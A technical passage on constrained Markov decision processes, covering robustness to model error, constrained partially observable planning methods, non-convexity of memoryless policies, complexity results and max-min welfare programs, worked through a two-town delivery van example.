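### When the transition probabilities are wrong

Neither a solver nor a simulation can detect an error in the model they both use. Let P be the model's transition probabilities and P̂ the real ones. Let x̂ be the policy's real occupancy measure, and let v_i(s) be the total that the model predicts for stakeholder i from state s, without the factor 1 − γ. Multiplying the real flow constraints by v_i and adding them up, as in the derivation of the dual, gives

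V_i = Σ_{s,a} x̂(s,a) · [ v_i(s) − γ Σ_{s′} P̂(s′ | s, a) v_i(s′) ]

where V_i is the value the model predicts. In the model, v_i(s) is the policy's average of r_i(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v_i(s′) over its actions. Substituting this and writing V̂_i for the real value gives

V̂_i − V_i = γ Σ_{s,a} x̂(s,a) Σ_{s′} [ P̂(s′ | s, a) − P(s′ | s, a) ] v_i(s′).

So an error in the model matters in proportion to the time the policy really spends on the action concerned, and to how much the stakeholder cares which state comes next. Suppose the model puts at most a share ε of the probability on the wrong next states, and rewards lie between 0 and 1. Then v_i lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), and

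|V̂_i − V_i| ≤ γε/(1 − γ).

Suppose one in ten of the van's trips fails because of ice, leaving the van where it started that day. The operator, whose model has no ice, uses the policy that stays in North with probability 2/3 each day. In the model, this policy's values for North and South are 1/2 and 1/4. With ice, they are about 0.513 and 0.231, so South gets less than it was promised and North gets a little more than predicted. South's shortfall of 0.019 is well below the general bound of 0.1, mainly because the van spends only about a quarter of its time driving.

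Small model errors matter more over long horizons. Suppose γ = 0.99 and the model predicts that a van in North always stays there, but in reality it has a 1% chance each day of ending up in South, where the policy then keeps it. North's value is then about 0.50 instead of 1. The general bound on the loss is 0.99 here, about twice the actual loss.

The optimum meets a binding promise exactly, so any error in the wrong direction breaks it. Such errors are also more likely than chance would suggest, because the solver favors actions that seem to serve stakeholders while giving up little else. If the operator estimates the reliability of ten roads to South from a few trips each, the solver picks the road with the best record, and that record is probably partly due to luck.

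The simplest protection is to raise every demand by γε/(1 − γ), which keeps the program linear. For the van, this means raising South's demand to 0.35 to be sure of delivering 0.25. North's predicted value then falls from 0.5 to 0.3, a large loss to guard against a shortfall of 0.019. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the margin is 0.99, and hardly any demand could still be met after such an increase.

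### Robust versions

A robust constrained MDP sets the margin more precisely. The operator specifies a set of possible models and requires each constraint to hold in all of them. How much of the convex formulation still applies depends on which parts of the model are uncertain.

Uncertain rewards are easy to handle because x does not depend on them. A stakeholder's worst-case value is the minimum of several linear functions of x, which is concave. If linear inequalities describe the possible rewards, linear-programming duality turns the problem back into a linear program. Kalagarla and colleagues use this method for their two agents, each of which prepares for the worst behaviour of the other that still meets the other's own requirement. Neither agent affects the other's movements, so the other's behaviour matters only through the shared reward, and the max-min problem becomes the small program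 that took 57 seconds.

Uncertain transition probabilities are harder to handle. With one reward, Bellman's equation still works if the uncertainty about each state and action is separate from the rest. The equation then has a minimum over the possible probabilities inside the maximum over actions, and repeated substitution still converges to its solution. However, the dual program is no longer convex in general. Its inequalities now require v(s) to be at least the minimum of several linear expressions in v, so v(s) only has to be at least as large as one of them. If two solutions satisfy this requirement through different expressions, v(s) at their midpoint may be smaller than both expressions.

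With several stakeholders, the worst case for one need not be the worst case for another. If the share of failed trips can be anything from 0 to 10%, more failures hurt South but keep the van in North for longer. The best stationary policy that guarantees South 1/4 stays in North with probability 17/27 each day. South gets exactly 1/4 if a tenth of the trips fail, and North gets 17/37, about 0.459, if none do. The operator has to plan for both cases, although they cannot both occur.

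A single coin toss does better. With probability 19/36 the van sets out for South at once, trying again after any failed trip, and otherwise it stays in North for good. This guarantees South the same 1/4 and gives North 17/36, or about 0.472, whatever the ice conditions. If the model were known, some stationary policy would match the coin toss, but none does here because two policies with the same occupancy measure in one possible model can have different ones in another.

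Allowing a coin toss on the first day restores convexity, because the worst case of a toss between two policies is at least as good as the average of their two worst cases. With Slater's condition, the duality gap is then zero again. But the answer is still not easy to compute. For fixed weights, the Lagrangian adds up values that each have their own worst-case model, so it is not the value of any single reward in a robust MDP, and Bellman's equation does not apply. Using one common worst case for the weighted sum would make the equation apply again, but it would overstate what each stakeholder is sure to get. For the policy with probability 17/27 and weights 1 and 2, the common worst case is about 0.972, while the separate guarantees add up to 0.959.

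## Partial observation with memory: histories and beliefs (from the 1980s)

The policies so far choose actions based on the current state, but often the agent cannot see it, as when a bridge inspector hears a rattle and has to guess at the crack causing it. A partially observable MDP (POMDP), introduced by Karl Johan Åström in 1965, adds a set of observations to an MDP, along with the probability O(o | s) of each observation o in each state s. The agent sees only the observations. Its history is the list of its observations and actions so far, and a policy with full memory gives the probability of each action after each history.

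Suppose the driver cannot see which town the van is in and gets no other signal, but knows the van starts in North and that moves always succeed. Staying on the first day, moving on the second and staying from then on still gives (1/2, 1/4), and the driver only has to count days. A driver who also remembers whether the van has moved always knows the town and can follow any policy that a driver who sees it could. The attainable set is therefore the whole triangle, and not seeing the town starts to matter only when moves can fail.

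### One variable for each history

The agent always knows its history, so the history can serve as a state. Let b_h(s) be the probability that the underlying state is s given the history h. This probability does not depend on the policy, because the policy's probabilities for the actions in h multiply the likelihood of every state by the same factor, which cancels. The probability Pr(o | h, a) of the next observation therefore does not depend on the policy either.

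Let x(h,a) be the discounted weight of reaching history h and then taking action a. If hao denotes the history h followed by action a and observation o, the flow constraints are

Σ_{a′} x(hao,a′) = γ · Pr(o | h, a) · x(h,a)

and, for the first observation, Σ_a x(o,a) = (1 − γ) · Pr(o). Stakeholder i's value is

V_i = Σ_{h,a} x(h,a) · Σ_s b_h(s) r_i(s,a).

All of this is linear in x, so the attainable value vectors still form a convex set, and guaranteeing a stakeholder a minimum value still adds one linear inequality. Convexity also follows because the agent can choose randomly between two policies at the start and remember which one it chose.

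The drawback is the number of variables. With two actions per day, these are the numbers of histories:

| Days | No signal | Two possible observations |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 42 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 699,050 |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | about 733 billion |

The program has two variables for each history, one per action, so a model with two towns, two observations and a horizon of 20 days needs about 1.5 trillion variables. It would need only 80 if the driver could see the town.

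### Beliefs

Many histories lead to the same probabilities over states. The vector b of these probabilities is called the belief. After action a and observation o, Bayes' rule updates it to

b′(s′) = O(o | s′) · Σ_s P(s′ | s, a) b(s) / Pr(o | b, a).

Suppose again that one trip in ten fails because of ice, leaving the van where it was. After one attempt to leave North, a driver with no signal believes that the van is in South with probability 0.9. If the driver then receives a radio signal that identifies the right town 80% of the time, and it indicates South, the probability rises to 0.72/0.74, or about 0.97.

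Any plan has the same expected results after two histories with the same belief, so the belief can replace the history as the state. The flow constraints then have the original form, with beliefs in place of states. For the painted-over van without ice, the only beliefs are "certainly North" and "certainly South", and the program is the four-variable one from 1960s theory. With ice and no signal, the belief depends only on how many times the van has tried to move. The probability of South starts at 0, then becomes 0.9, 0.18, 0.756 and so on, approaching 1/2 without repeating. Over 20 days there are only 210 combinations of date and belief, compared with about a million histories. Over an infinite horizon, however, the program has infinitely many variables.

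The best plans in this example are still simple. The driver can try once to reach South and then stay put, which gives (0.05, 0.45). Mixing this plan with "always stay" gives South a promised 1/4 and North 17/36, exactly as much as a sighted driver could. If the trip fails, the van stays in North and still benefits that stakeholder. The blind driver does worse only at the end of the range, because a sighted driver can try again after a failure and promise South up to 9/19 (about 0.474), while the blind driver can promise at most 0.45.

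### How hard exact planning is

Müller and Montúfar (2021), in *The Geometry of Memoryless Stochastic Policy Optimization in Infinite-Horizon POMDPs*, summarize the two main hardness results. Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that finding an exactly optimal policy is PSPACE-complete when the horizon is at most polynomial in the size of the model. Such problems can be solved with polynomial memory, but no polynomial-time method is known, and most researchers expect that none exists. The same problem with visible states takes polynomial time.

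Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved that the infinite-horizon problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can tell, for every model, whether some policy's value exceeds a given threshold. With discounting, only the exact problem is undecidable. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, ignoring everything after day T changes a value by at most γ^T, so the program over histories can approximate the optimal value to any accuracy. At γ = 1/2, ten days are enough for an error of 0.001. At γ = 0.99 it takes 688 days, and with two actions and two observations there are about 10^414 histories of up to that length.

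Adding constraints cannot make the problem easier in general, since the unconstrained problem is a special case. However, according to Zaccaria, Jordan and colleagues (2026) in *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, Khonji and co-authors showed in 2019 how to compute approximately optimal and approximately feasible policies in time polynomial in the size of the model, for any fixed horizon.

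### Planning with a remaining budget

Practical algorithms for constrained POMDPs date from about 2008. *Piecewise Linear Dynamic Programming for Constrained POMDPs* (Isom, Meyn and Braatz, 2008) extended backward induction by storing both the objective and the constrained cost for every plan and state. At each step the method discards plans that exceed the cost limit or do worse than others that meet it.

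In their example, an agent must raise an alarm soon after a hidden change, with a false-alarm probability of at most 0.2. The reported policy raises the alarm when the probability of a change exceeds 0.40, and its expected delay is about 4 steps. This threshold conflicts with the false-alarm limit. The most informative observation is only four times as likely after the change as before it, so if the process starts below the threshold, the probability of a change is at most 0.73 when the alarm goes off, and the chance of a false alarm is at least 0.27.

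*Point-Based Value Iteration for Constrained POMDPs* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2011) identified two flaws in the method. The method considers only deterministic policies, and it applies the whole limit at every intermediate step, although the limit concerns only the total from the start. In the paper's counterexample, the agent can use a certain action only once. The action earns 1 if the hidden state is still good and costs 1 in any case. The state starts out good and goes bad with probability 0.1 per step. With γ = 0.9 and a limit of 0.95 on the discounted cost, a deterministic policy cannot act immediately, so the best one waits a step and earns 0.81 in expectation. Acting immediately with probability 0.95, and otherwise never, earns 0.95.

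Their own algorithm adds the remaining budget to the belief, as an earlier section added South's outstanding debt to the state. If d is the budget and C(b,a) is the expected cost of taking action a at belief b today, tomorrow's budget is (d − C(b,a))/γ. The algorithm samples pairs of beliefs and budgets, and for each pair a small linear program chooses a mixture of plans, at most two when there is one constraint. To save computation, the algorithm divides tomorrow's budget among the observations in proportion to their probabilities, even if spending more after one of them would be better.

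Kim and colleagues matched the best randomized policy on the small example and reported that the method scales to a problem with thousands of states. But the method does not guarantee that the policy meets the limit, so Walraven and Spaan (2018) left it out of their comparisons in *Column Generation Algorithms for Constrained POMDPs*.

### A finite set of beliefs

Poupart, Malhotra and colleagues (2015), in *Approximate Linear Programming for Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, solve the program over beliefs directly. If the agent can reach only finitely many beliefs, the result is exact. Otherwise they choose a finite set of beliefs, which must include, for each state, the belief that gives that state probability 1. They replace every other belief with a weighted average of beliefs in the set. This program's optimal value is an upper bound on the true optimal value.

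The icy van shows the effect of the averaging. Suppose the set contains only "certainly North" and "certainly South". After one attempted trip, the program replaces the belief 0.9 with certainty of South at weight 0.9 and certainty of North at weight 0.1. This is equivalent to letting the driver see where the van is, so the program gives the sighted driver's solution. With a promise of 1/4 to South, the driver stays with probability 17/27 each day until the van seems to have moved. But the driver learns nothing from an attempt, and after each one the recovered policy draws "South" with probability 0.9 and "North" with probability 0.1, whether or not the van moved. South then gets 25/108, about 0.231, instead of 1/4. Adding the belief 0.9 to the set makes the program's answer exact.

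Poupart and colleagues prove that the policy's true cost can be above or below the limit. Their policy has finitely many internal states, so they can compute its exact cost by solving a system of linear equations. If this cost exceeds the limit, they lower the limit in the program and solve again. For a single cost, a binary search finds the right adjustment. The final policy then meets the original limit but gives up some reward. The difference between the program's upper bound and the policy's exact reward is the most that could still be gained, and the algorithm adds beliefs until this gap is small enough.

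### Mixing whole policies

Column generation avoids a large program over beliefs. Its unknowns are the probabilities of using each of a list of complete policies, like the program for an operator with 20 base policies in the previous section, but the algorithm extends the list as needed. Yost and Washburn proposed it for these problems in 2000. With one promise to keep, it works as follows:

1. Start the list with the policy that serves the promise best.
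2. Solve the small linear program over the list, which gives a mixture of policies and a Lagrange multiplier λ.
3. Solve an ordinary POMDP, without constraints, for the objective plus λ times the promised stakeholder's reward.
4. Add the resulting policy to the list and return to step 2, until λ stops changing.

For the painted-over van without ice, the list starts with "go South and stay", whose values are (0, 1/2). South's value exceeds the promise of 1/4, so λ is 0. Step 3 then maximizes North's value alone and finds "always stay", with values (1, 0). The program mixes the two equally, for values of (1/2, 1/4), and λ becomes 2. At this λ, no policy scores higher than the two on the list, so the mixture is optimal and the algorithm stops. Dual ascent kept alternating between these two policies because it didn't store the earlier one, whereas column generation stores both.

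Step 3 still requires solving a POMDP, and doing so exactly over a finite horizon is PSPACE-complete. Walraven and Spaan solve it approximately within a time limit and convert the result into a graph of actions and transitions, whose exact reward and cost are easy to compute. The mixture therefore meets the cost limit in expectation whenever the starting policy does, even if the solver has not found the best policies. The solver also produces an upper bound, which shows how far from optimal the mixture could be.

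They compared the algorithm with a finite-horizon version of the method of Poupart and colleagues. A robot earns 1,000 for reaching a goal within ten steps, under a limit on the expected number of moves. Both methods found the optimum on the two smallest maps. The larger ones separated them:

| Map and limit | Column generation: reward | Gap to upper bound | Finite set of beliefs: reward | Gap to upper bound |
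|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze20, 1 move | 60.22 | 0.01 | 46.73 | 44.62 |
| Maze20, 4 moves | 182.49 | 14.48 | 62.01 | 199.29 |
| Hallway, 4 moves | 240.16 | 102.25 | 88.71 | 313.80 |

The gap on the last map is large enough that even the better policy might be far from optimal.

Column generation also extends to several agents that share only a budget, since step 3 can treat each agent separately. Walraven and Spaan planned repairs for up to six bridges in uncertain condition over 24 steps. For six bridges, with a budget of one fifth of what an unconstrained plan would spend, the reward was 45,705, within 69 of the upper bound. This took about 24 minutes to compute. Four times that budget raised the reward to only 51,620. The expected cost exceeded the limit in two of the 20 bridge problems, by about 0.01%, probably because of numerical tolerance in the solver. At most one bridge needs a random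 choice of policy.

### Searching while acting

The methods above plan in advance. In 2018 Jongmin Lee, Pascal Poupart and others combined constraints with Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates possible futures from the current belief, focusing on the promising ones. The search scores actions by reward minus λ times cost, raising λ when the estimated cost exceeds the limit and lowering it otherwise. It needs only a simulator, not an explicit model. Its guarantee is asymptotic and needs extra assumptions, as Zaccaria and colleagues point out, so a search that stops after a fixed number of simulations may exceed the cost limit.

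Search can also be too cautious. *Online Planning for Constrained POMDPs with Continuous Spaces through Dual Ascent* (2022) describes 50 searches on a problem in which the agent must walk towards a lit area to find out where it is. A step of 10 risks overshooting and violating the limit, while steps of 1 and 5 should have no expected cost, because the agent can recover afterwards. Ordinary search included the cost of bad follow-up moves that it tried only to explore, so it overestimated the cost of the safe steps and favoured overly cautious actions. When the search instead passed back the cost of the lowest-cost follow-up move, it found the best step, 5.

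### A limit on the average over signals

Even an exact solution bounds only the average cost over all histories. A policy may exceed the limit after one observation if its cost is low enough after another. *Anytime Probabilistically Constrained Provably Convergent Online Belief Space Planning* (2024) argues that such a constraint is not enough to ensure safety. *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2023) attributes the odd behaviour of constrained POMDP policies to the failure of Bellman's principle and limits expected cost for individual histories.

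In the van example, the mixture that column generation found gives South nothing in half of all cases, and the driver knows after the coin toss whether this is one of them. If a plan had to be able to meet the outstanding debt to South after every history, the mixture would fail on the first morning. The plan that counts days would meet this requirement, since South is due 1/2 on the second morning and gets exactly that.

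### Remembering only recent days

Most of these methods assume a known model. Learning one is even harder, and may take exponentially many samples in the worst case, according to Zaccaria and colleagues. Their algorithm, from October 2026, treats the last l actions and l + 1 observations as the state of an ordinary constrained MDP and adjusts a Lagrange multiplier as it learns.

The approximation works if old information fades. They assume that whenever two different beliefs receive the same action and observation, the distance between them shrinks by at least a factor 1 − κ. The value of any policy on these windows then differs between the approximate and the real model by at most

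δ = 2(1 − κ)^l / (1 − γ)²

where rewards lie between 0 and 1 and values are plain discounted totals, without the factor 1 − γ. In the other direction, every policy with full memory has a counterpart on windows whose reward and cost are both within δ. The proof computes the share of time that the full-memory policy spends on each window and action, and recovers a stationary policy by the usual division.

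Lowering the cost limit by δ therefore ensures that any policy meeting the lowered limit in the approximate model also meets the original limit. However, the approximate model can be very large. With κ = 1/2 and γ = 0.9, keeping the error to 0.1 on totals of up to 10 requires l = 11, or about 11 million states for two actions and two observations. The algorithm's own guarantee is weaker because it bounds the average reward loss and average violation over the course of learning, not those of each policy. Zaccaria and colleagues tested the algorithm on a partially observable grid world and observed convergence for different window lengths.

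The painted-over van violates the assumption. When the van stays where it is and the driver sees nothing, the beliefs "certainly North" and "certainly South" remain as far apart as before, so κ would have to be zero. If the driver remembers only the last ten actions and all of them were "stay", he cannot tell whether the van left North eleven days ago or never left.

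## Partial observation without memory: a non-convex problem (from the 1990s)

Planning over histories or beliefs keeps the problem convex, but the programs are often enormous, so many practical controllers keep little or no memory. A memoryless policy chooses its action from the current observation alone, so it needs only one list of action probabilities per observation. Satinder Singh, Tommi Jaakkola and Michael Jordan showed in 1994 that such policies may have to randomize to do well. A memoryless policy must also use the same probabilities in all states that produce the same observation. Written in terms of occupancy measures, this requirement contains products of unknowns, which make the problem non-convex.

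### One probability for two towns

Suppose the driver cannot tell the towns apart and remembers nothing, not even the date. The only choice left is the probability p of staying, which has to be the same in both towns:

x(North, stay) / [x(North, stay) + x(North, move)] = x(South, stay) / [x(South, stay) + x(South, move)]

Multiplying out and cancelling the common term gives

x(North, stay) · x(South, move) = x(North, move) · x(South, stay).

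The flow constraints are linear as before, but this equation is quadratic. Both p = 1 and p = 0 satisfy it, and their midpoint does not:

| | x(North, stay) | x(North, move) | x(South, stay) | x(South, move) | Left side | Right side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| p = 0 | 0 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| Midpoint | 1/2 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/6 | 1/12 | 0 |

The midpoint lies in the occupancy polytope, and a sighted driver can produce it by staying in North with probability 3/5 and always leaving South. The blind driver cannot produce it, because that policy requires acting differently in the two towns.

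Setting q = p in the formulas of the first section gives

V_N = p(2 − p) / (3 − 2p)  and  V_S = p(1 − p) / (3 − 2p).

The two values add up to p. As p goes from 0 to 1, the value vector moves along an arc from (0, 0) to (1, 0), while a sighted driver could reach the whole triangle. V_S is largest where its derivative is zero, which happens when 2p² − 6p + 3 = 0, or p = (3 − √3)/2 ≈ 0.634. At that point North gets 1/2 and South gets 1 − √3/2 ≈ 0.134, so no blind memoryless policy can give South the promised 1/4.

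Lengthening the horizon to γ = 0.99 raises the most South can get to only about 0.43, while a sighted driver could give South 0.99.

The set is curved because p affects how much time the van spends in each town. If a fair coin picks the starting town, the van spends half its time in each town whatever p is. Every x(s,a) is then linear in p, so the blind driver's occupancy measures form a line segment, which is convex.

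### Straight pieces and curved edges

In general, the attainable set is the intersection of the occupancy polytope with the set of all x whose action probabilities the agent can produce from its observations. *Geometry and Determinism of Optimal Stationary Control* (Montúfar, Ghazi-Zahedi and Ay, 2015) shows how to divide this set into convex pieces. An observation is ambiguous if more than one state can produce it. Fixing the action probabilities at the ambiguous observations leaves only choices in states that the agent can identify, and these choices form an ordinary MDP whose polytope is one convex piece. The attainable set is the union of infinitely many such pieces, one for each way of fixing those probabilities.

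A linear objective reaches its maximum at a corner of some piece, so some optimal policy randomizes only at ambiguous observations. With U ambiguous observations and A actions, such a policy needs at most U(A − 1) positive action probabilities beyond one per observation. Montúfar and colleagues prove that some problems require all U(A − 1). In one of their examples, an agent sees the same observation in all n states and can leave a state only by correctly guessing which one it is in. Any fixed guess eventually leaves it stuck, and the best memoryless policy picks each of the n actions with equal probability.

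The pieces also suggest a way to compute a policy. With one ambiguous observation and two actions, an operator can try many values of a single probability and solve a linear program for each, with the stakeholders' promises as constraints. But the number of combinations to try grows exponentially with the number of such probabilities, U(A − 1).

Müller and Montúfar replaced the infinitely many pieces with finitely many polynomial equations and inequalities. If each state produces only one observation, a model with S states, O observations and A actions needs (S − O)(A − 1) quadratic equations in addition to the flow constraints. That is one equation for the blind van and none when the agent sees the state. Noisy observations lead to polynomials of higher degree, up to the number of states that an observation involves. The corners of the set are still the deterministic memoryless policies,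 and the same corners are neighbours as before, but some of the edges between them are curved.

The description assumes that the agent spends some time in every state under every policy. The equations compare each state with one reference state that looks the same. If the agent never visits the reference state, both sides of those equations are zero, and the policy can use different action probabilities in the other states that look the same.

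### Local optima and solvers

The smallest example in the 2021 paper is the van example in different notation. A fair coin picks the starting town, γ is 1/2, and the objective is V_N + V_S. The actions are "be in North tomorrow" and "be in South tomorrow". The driver always receives signal 1 in North, and receives signal 1 or signal 2 with equal probability in South. The probability of heading North from South is therefore the average of the probabilities of heading North after each signal. Solving for the probability after signal 2 and requiring it to lie between 0 and 1 gives two quadratic inequalities.

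The best memoryless policy heads North on signal 1 and South on signal 2, for a total of 5/6. The general-purpose solver Ipopt found it in 0.01 seconds, and a sum-of-squares relaxation certified that no memoryless policy does better. Of 15 gradient searches from random starting policies, five ended at a worse local optimum, with a reported total of 0.747 (the exact value is 3/4). The paper describes this optimum as the policy that always heads North, but small changes improve that policy. The policy that fits is always heading South. If the driver occasionally headed North on signal 1 instead, they would stay in North more often, but they would also leave South more often, since signal 1 appears on half of the days there, and the loss is larger than the gain.

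In the first section, a starting distribution that covered both towns removed the bad stationary point. Here the van already starts in each town with equal probability, so better exploration does not help. The difficulty arises because the van receives the same signal in both towns, so a policy without memory must use the same action probabilities in both.

A larger test used a maze with 13 cells, seven observations and four actions, which gives 18 quadratic equations. Ipopt took about 0.03 seconds. Under the resulting policy, the agent turns left or right with roughly equal probability in corridors that look alike, and it spends 3.3% of its time at the goal. The goal is eight moves from either restart cell, so an agent that always knew which cell it was in would reach the goal every nine steps and spend about 11% of its time there.

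Müller and Montúfar (2022), in *Solving infinite-horizon POMDPs with memoryless stochastic policies in state-action space*, compared three methods on random mazes with up to 199 states at a discount factor of 0.9999: the program over occupancy measures, a program over values (described below) and direct optimization of the policy's parameters. The rewards were comparable, but solution times grew fastest for direct optimization and slowest for the occupancy program. On the program over values, the solver Ipopt failed to converge in about 15% of the problems with a discount factor of at least 0.9999, and the reward comparison excludes those failures. Ipopt searches only for local optima, so these results show that the occupancy program is fast and stable but don't show that its policies are optimal.

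Montúfar's group tested whether limited randomization makes learning easier. In their maze, two cells look the same, and an agent that always makes the same move there never reaches the reward. Their theorem bounds the extra randomization by 6, while a general policy has 30 free parameters. They trained five families of policies with 2, 11, 23, 29 and 30 parameters. The family with 23 learned best on average over five runs, which fits their claim that fewer parameters mean faster learning. But the theorem guarantees an optimal policy only in the family with all 30 parameters, so it does not explain why 23 were enough. The evidence is also weak because it comes from one maze and one learning rate.

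### How hard the problem is

Littman showed in 1994 that finding the best deterministic memoryless policy is NP-complete, according to *On the Computational Complexity of Stochastic Controller Optimization in POMDPs* (Vlassis, Littman and Barber, 2011). For a blind agent, the deterministic problem is trivial because there is only one candidate policy per action. Vlassis, Littman and Barber proved that the problem becomes NP-hard when the blind agent may randomize.

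Their proof uses independent sets, which are sets of nodes in a network with no links between them. Finding the largest one is NP-hard. The states and the actions both correspond to the nodes, and action a always leads to state a, so each state is the action drawn at the previous step. The costs are chosen so that the expected cost, apart from a constant, is the probability that two independent draws from the policy give the same node or two linked nodes. Spreading the policy evenly over an independent set of k nodes makes that probability 1/k, and by a theorem of Motzkin and Straus, the minimum is 1/k when the set is as large as possible. Finding the best blind policy therefore gives the size of the largest independent set.

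The problem is also at least as hard as deciding whether a sum of square roots of whole numbers is below a given whole number. Nobody has shown that this question is in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. Square roots can arise even when every number in the model is rational. In the van example, the blind policy that serves South best is p = (3 − √3)/2, whereas a linear program with rational data always has a rational optimal solution.

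Vlassis and colleagues found one easy case, in which every action's transition probabilities are symmetric (moving from s to s′ is as likely as the reverse) and the reward in each state is proportional to that state's starting probability, whatever the action. Some deterministic policy is then optimal, and it can be found by trying each action. The van qualifies if its only reward is for being in North, whether it stays there that day or leaves.

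*Optimal Control of Infinite Horizon Partially Observable Decision Processes* (2009) reproduces a table of results on stationary policies. According to these results, no efficient algorithm can always find a policy within a fixed factor of the best stationary one unless P = NP. Vlassis and colleagues note that the existing results cover only deterministic controllers and leave the randomized case open.

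### A little memory

Christopher Amato, Daniel Bernstein and Shlomo Zilberstein gave an exact formulation in 2006 whose unknowns are the policy and the value of each state. It requires

v(s) = Σ_a π(a | s) · [ (1 − γ) r(s,a) + γ Σ_{s′} P(s′ | s, a) v(s′) ]

where π(a | s) is the chance of a in s after averaging over the observations. The products of π and v make these constraints quadratic. Their number does not depend on how much the agent can see, so the formulation does not become linear when the agent sees everything. With several stakeholders, each promise also needs its own set of values and its own quadratic equations, whereas over occupancy measures it still adds one linear inequality.

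Both formulations extend to finite-state controllers, which have K internal memory states. At each step the controller uses the current observation and memory state to choose an action and the next memory state. Such a controller is equivalent to a memoryless policy in an enlarged model whose states, observations and actions each include a memory state. If each original state produces one observation, the enlarged program has K(S − O)(AK − 1) quadratic equations. For the 13-cell maze, this gives 18 equations with one memory state, 84 with two and 360 with four.

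This growth is far slower than the growth in the number of histories, and a little memory can be enough. For example, the blind driver can keep the promise to South with two memory states, "has not moved yet" and "has moved". But for any fixed K the problem can still be non-convex, and the hardness results of Vlassis and colleagues also cover these controllers.

### When welfare weights stop working

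A non-convex set does not always harm the trade-off of interest. Between North and South, the blind driver's arc bulges outward, so every p above 0.634 is optimal for some weight on South, and the Lagrange multipliers work as they do with full observation. The only difference is that a given promise to South leaves less for North. If South is promised 0.1, North gets 0.745, compared with 0.8 for a sighted driver.

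The result changes when there is a third stakeholder, a parcel firm that earns 1 for each day the van drives. Its value is V_P = 1 − p, and the three values always add up to 1. If the operator promises North 1/2 and then maximizes the firm's value, the blind driver needs p ≥ 0.634, so the firm gets at most 0.366.

With weight λ on North, the Lagrangian is

V_P + λ(V_N − 1/2) = 1 − V_S + (λ − 1) V_N − λ/2.

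Serving South now only takes time away from the other two. The best response is always to move if λ is below 1 and always to stay if λ is above 1, so the bound is max(1 − λ/2, λ/2). Its lowest value is 1/2, at λ = 1, so the duality gap is 1/2 − 0.366, or about 0.134.

Worse, no weight makes the policy the operator wants optimal. At λ = 1 the combined objective is 1 at both extremes and only 0.866 at p = 0.634. With full observation, several policies could be optimal under the right weights, but the one the operator wanted was always among them. Here it is not, and adjusting the weights by dual ascent would never lead to it.

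Local search on the weighted objective can also stop at a suboptimal policy. For any λ between 1/2 and 3/2, always staying and always moving are both local optima. At λ = 1.2, for example, always staying scores 1.2 and always moving scores 1, but a driver who always moves lowers the score by staying slightly more often.

The same pattern can arise when the agent sees the state but the constraint is not linear in x. *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) limits the expected peak cost over a run. In its example, an agent with γ = 0.9 can stop, earning 4 at no cost, or continue, earning 8 at a cost of 1/2. The limit is 0.4, so a stationary policy must stop with probability at least 0.2 at each step and earns a discounted total of at most about 25.7. For any weight on the cost, the best response is again one of the extremes, stopping at once or always continuing, and the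 Lagrangian bound is 64.8.

### Tossing one coin

An operator can restore convexity by choosing at random between complete memoryless policies, once, before the van sets out. The attainable values are then all the averages of points on the arc. A fair coin between the two extremes closes the gap for the parcel firm:

| Policy | North | South | Parcel firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always stay | 1 | 0 | 0 |
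| Always move | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Stay with probability 0.634 each day | 0.5 | 0.134 | 0.366 |
| Toss a fair coin once between always staying and always moving | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

The coin toss's occupancy measure is exactly the midpoint that violated the quadratic equation. In the peak-cost example, a single toss that chooses to continue forever with probability 0.8 earns 64.8, with the same probability of ever incurring the cost as the stationary policy. Some policy models, including one that Montúfar and colleagues discuss, average deterministic policies at every step. This produces an ordinary memoryless policy, so the set of achievable occupancy measures remains non-convex.

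The driver, or a dispatcher who hands over the instructions, must remember the result of the coin toss for the whole run. Once the coin has landed, either North or the parcel firm gets nothing. A mixture also can't give a stakeholder more than the best single policy for that stakeholder does, so South's limit is still 0.134, and a promise of 1/4 still can't be met without memory.

Computation is also still hard. Column generation from the previous section can choose the mixture, but its step 3 must now find the best memoryless policy for given weights, which is NP-hard in general. If we use local search for that step, the algorithm can stop too early. For example, with a weight of 1.2 on North and a list that contains only "always move", a search that starts from that policy returns it again, and the algorithm stops as if no better policy existed.

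### Convex approximations with guarantees

The window method of Zaccaria and colleagues avoids the polynomial program by giving each window of recent actions and observations a fixed belief, whatever the policy did before the window began. The result is an ordinary constrained MDP with a convex occupancy set and no duality gap. The fixed belief is an approximation, because the probability of each hidden state given a window depends on the earlier policy, and this dependence makes the true occupancy set non-convex. The method builds on work by Anjarlekar and co-authors (2025) and by Jordan and Kamgarpour (2026) on problems without constraints.

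The previous section gave the bound δ on the error in the values, and the remedy of lowering the cost limit by δ. That remedy can cost much more than δ in the objective. If some policy stays below the original limit by ξ, the optimal reward in the tightened model falls short of the true optimum by at most

δ + 2δ / ((1 − γ)(ξ − 2δ)).

In the previous section's example, δ was about 0.1 with l = 11. If ξ is 1, the formula gives an upper bound of about 2.5 on the loss, for totals of up to 10. Extending the window to l = 20 reduces the bound to about 0.004 but multiplies the number of states by about 260,000.

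For the blind van, which violates the fading assumption, the approximation can be badly wrong. With l = 0, the model places the van at its starting point every day, so it predicts p for North and 0 for South. At p = 0.634, the correct values are 0.5 for North and 0.134 for South.

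## Max-min, leximin and Gini welfare as linear programs (from the 2010s)

In a constrained MDP, the operator must set a demand for each stakeholder in advance. A welfare function replaces these demands with a rule for comparing value vectors. When the agent sees the state, the attainable value vectors form a polytope, and linear programs can maximize max-min, leximin and generalized Gini welfare over it, even though none of these is linear in the values.

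### Maximizing the lowest value

Max-min welfare needs one new variable t, a floor under everyone's value:

maximize t subject to V_i ≥ t for every stakeholder i

The flow constraints do not change. At the optimum, t equals the lowest V_i, because otherwise t could be larger. Replacing V_i with V_i − b_i gives the program that cuts conflicting demands by equal amounts.

For the van, V_N + 2V_S is at most 1, so 3t is at most 1, and the optimum is V_N = V_S = 1/3. The policy from the first section that leaves North with probability 1/2 each day and then stays in South achieves this optimum.

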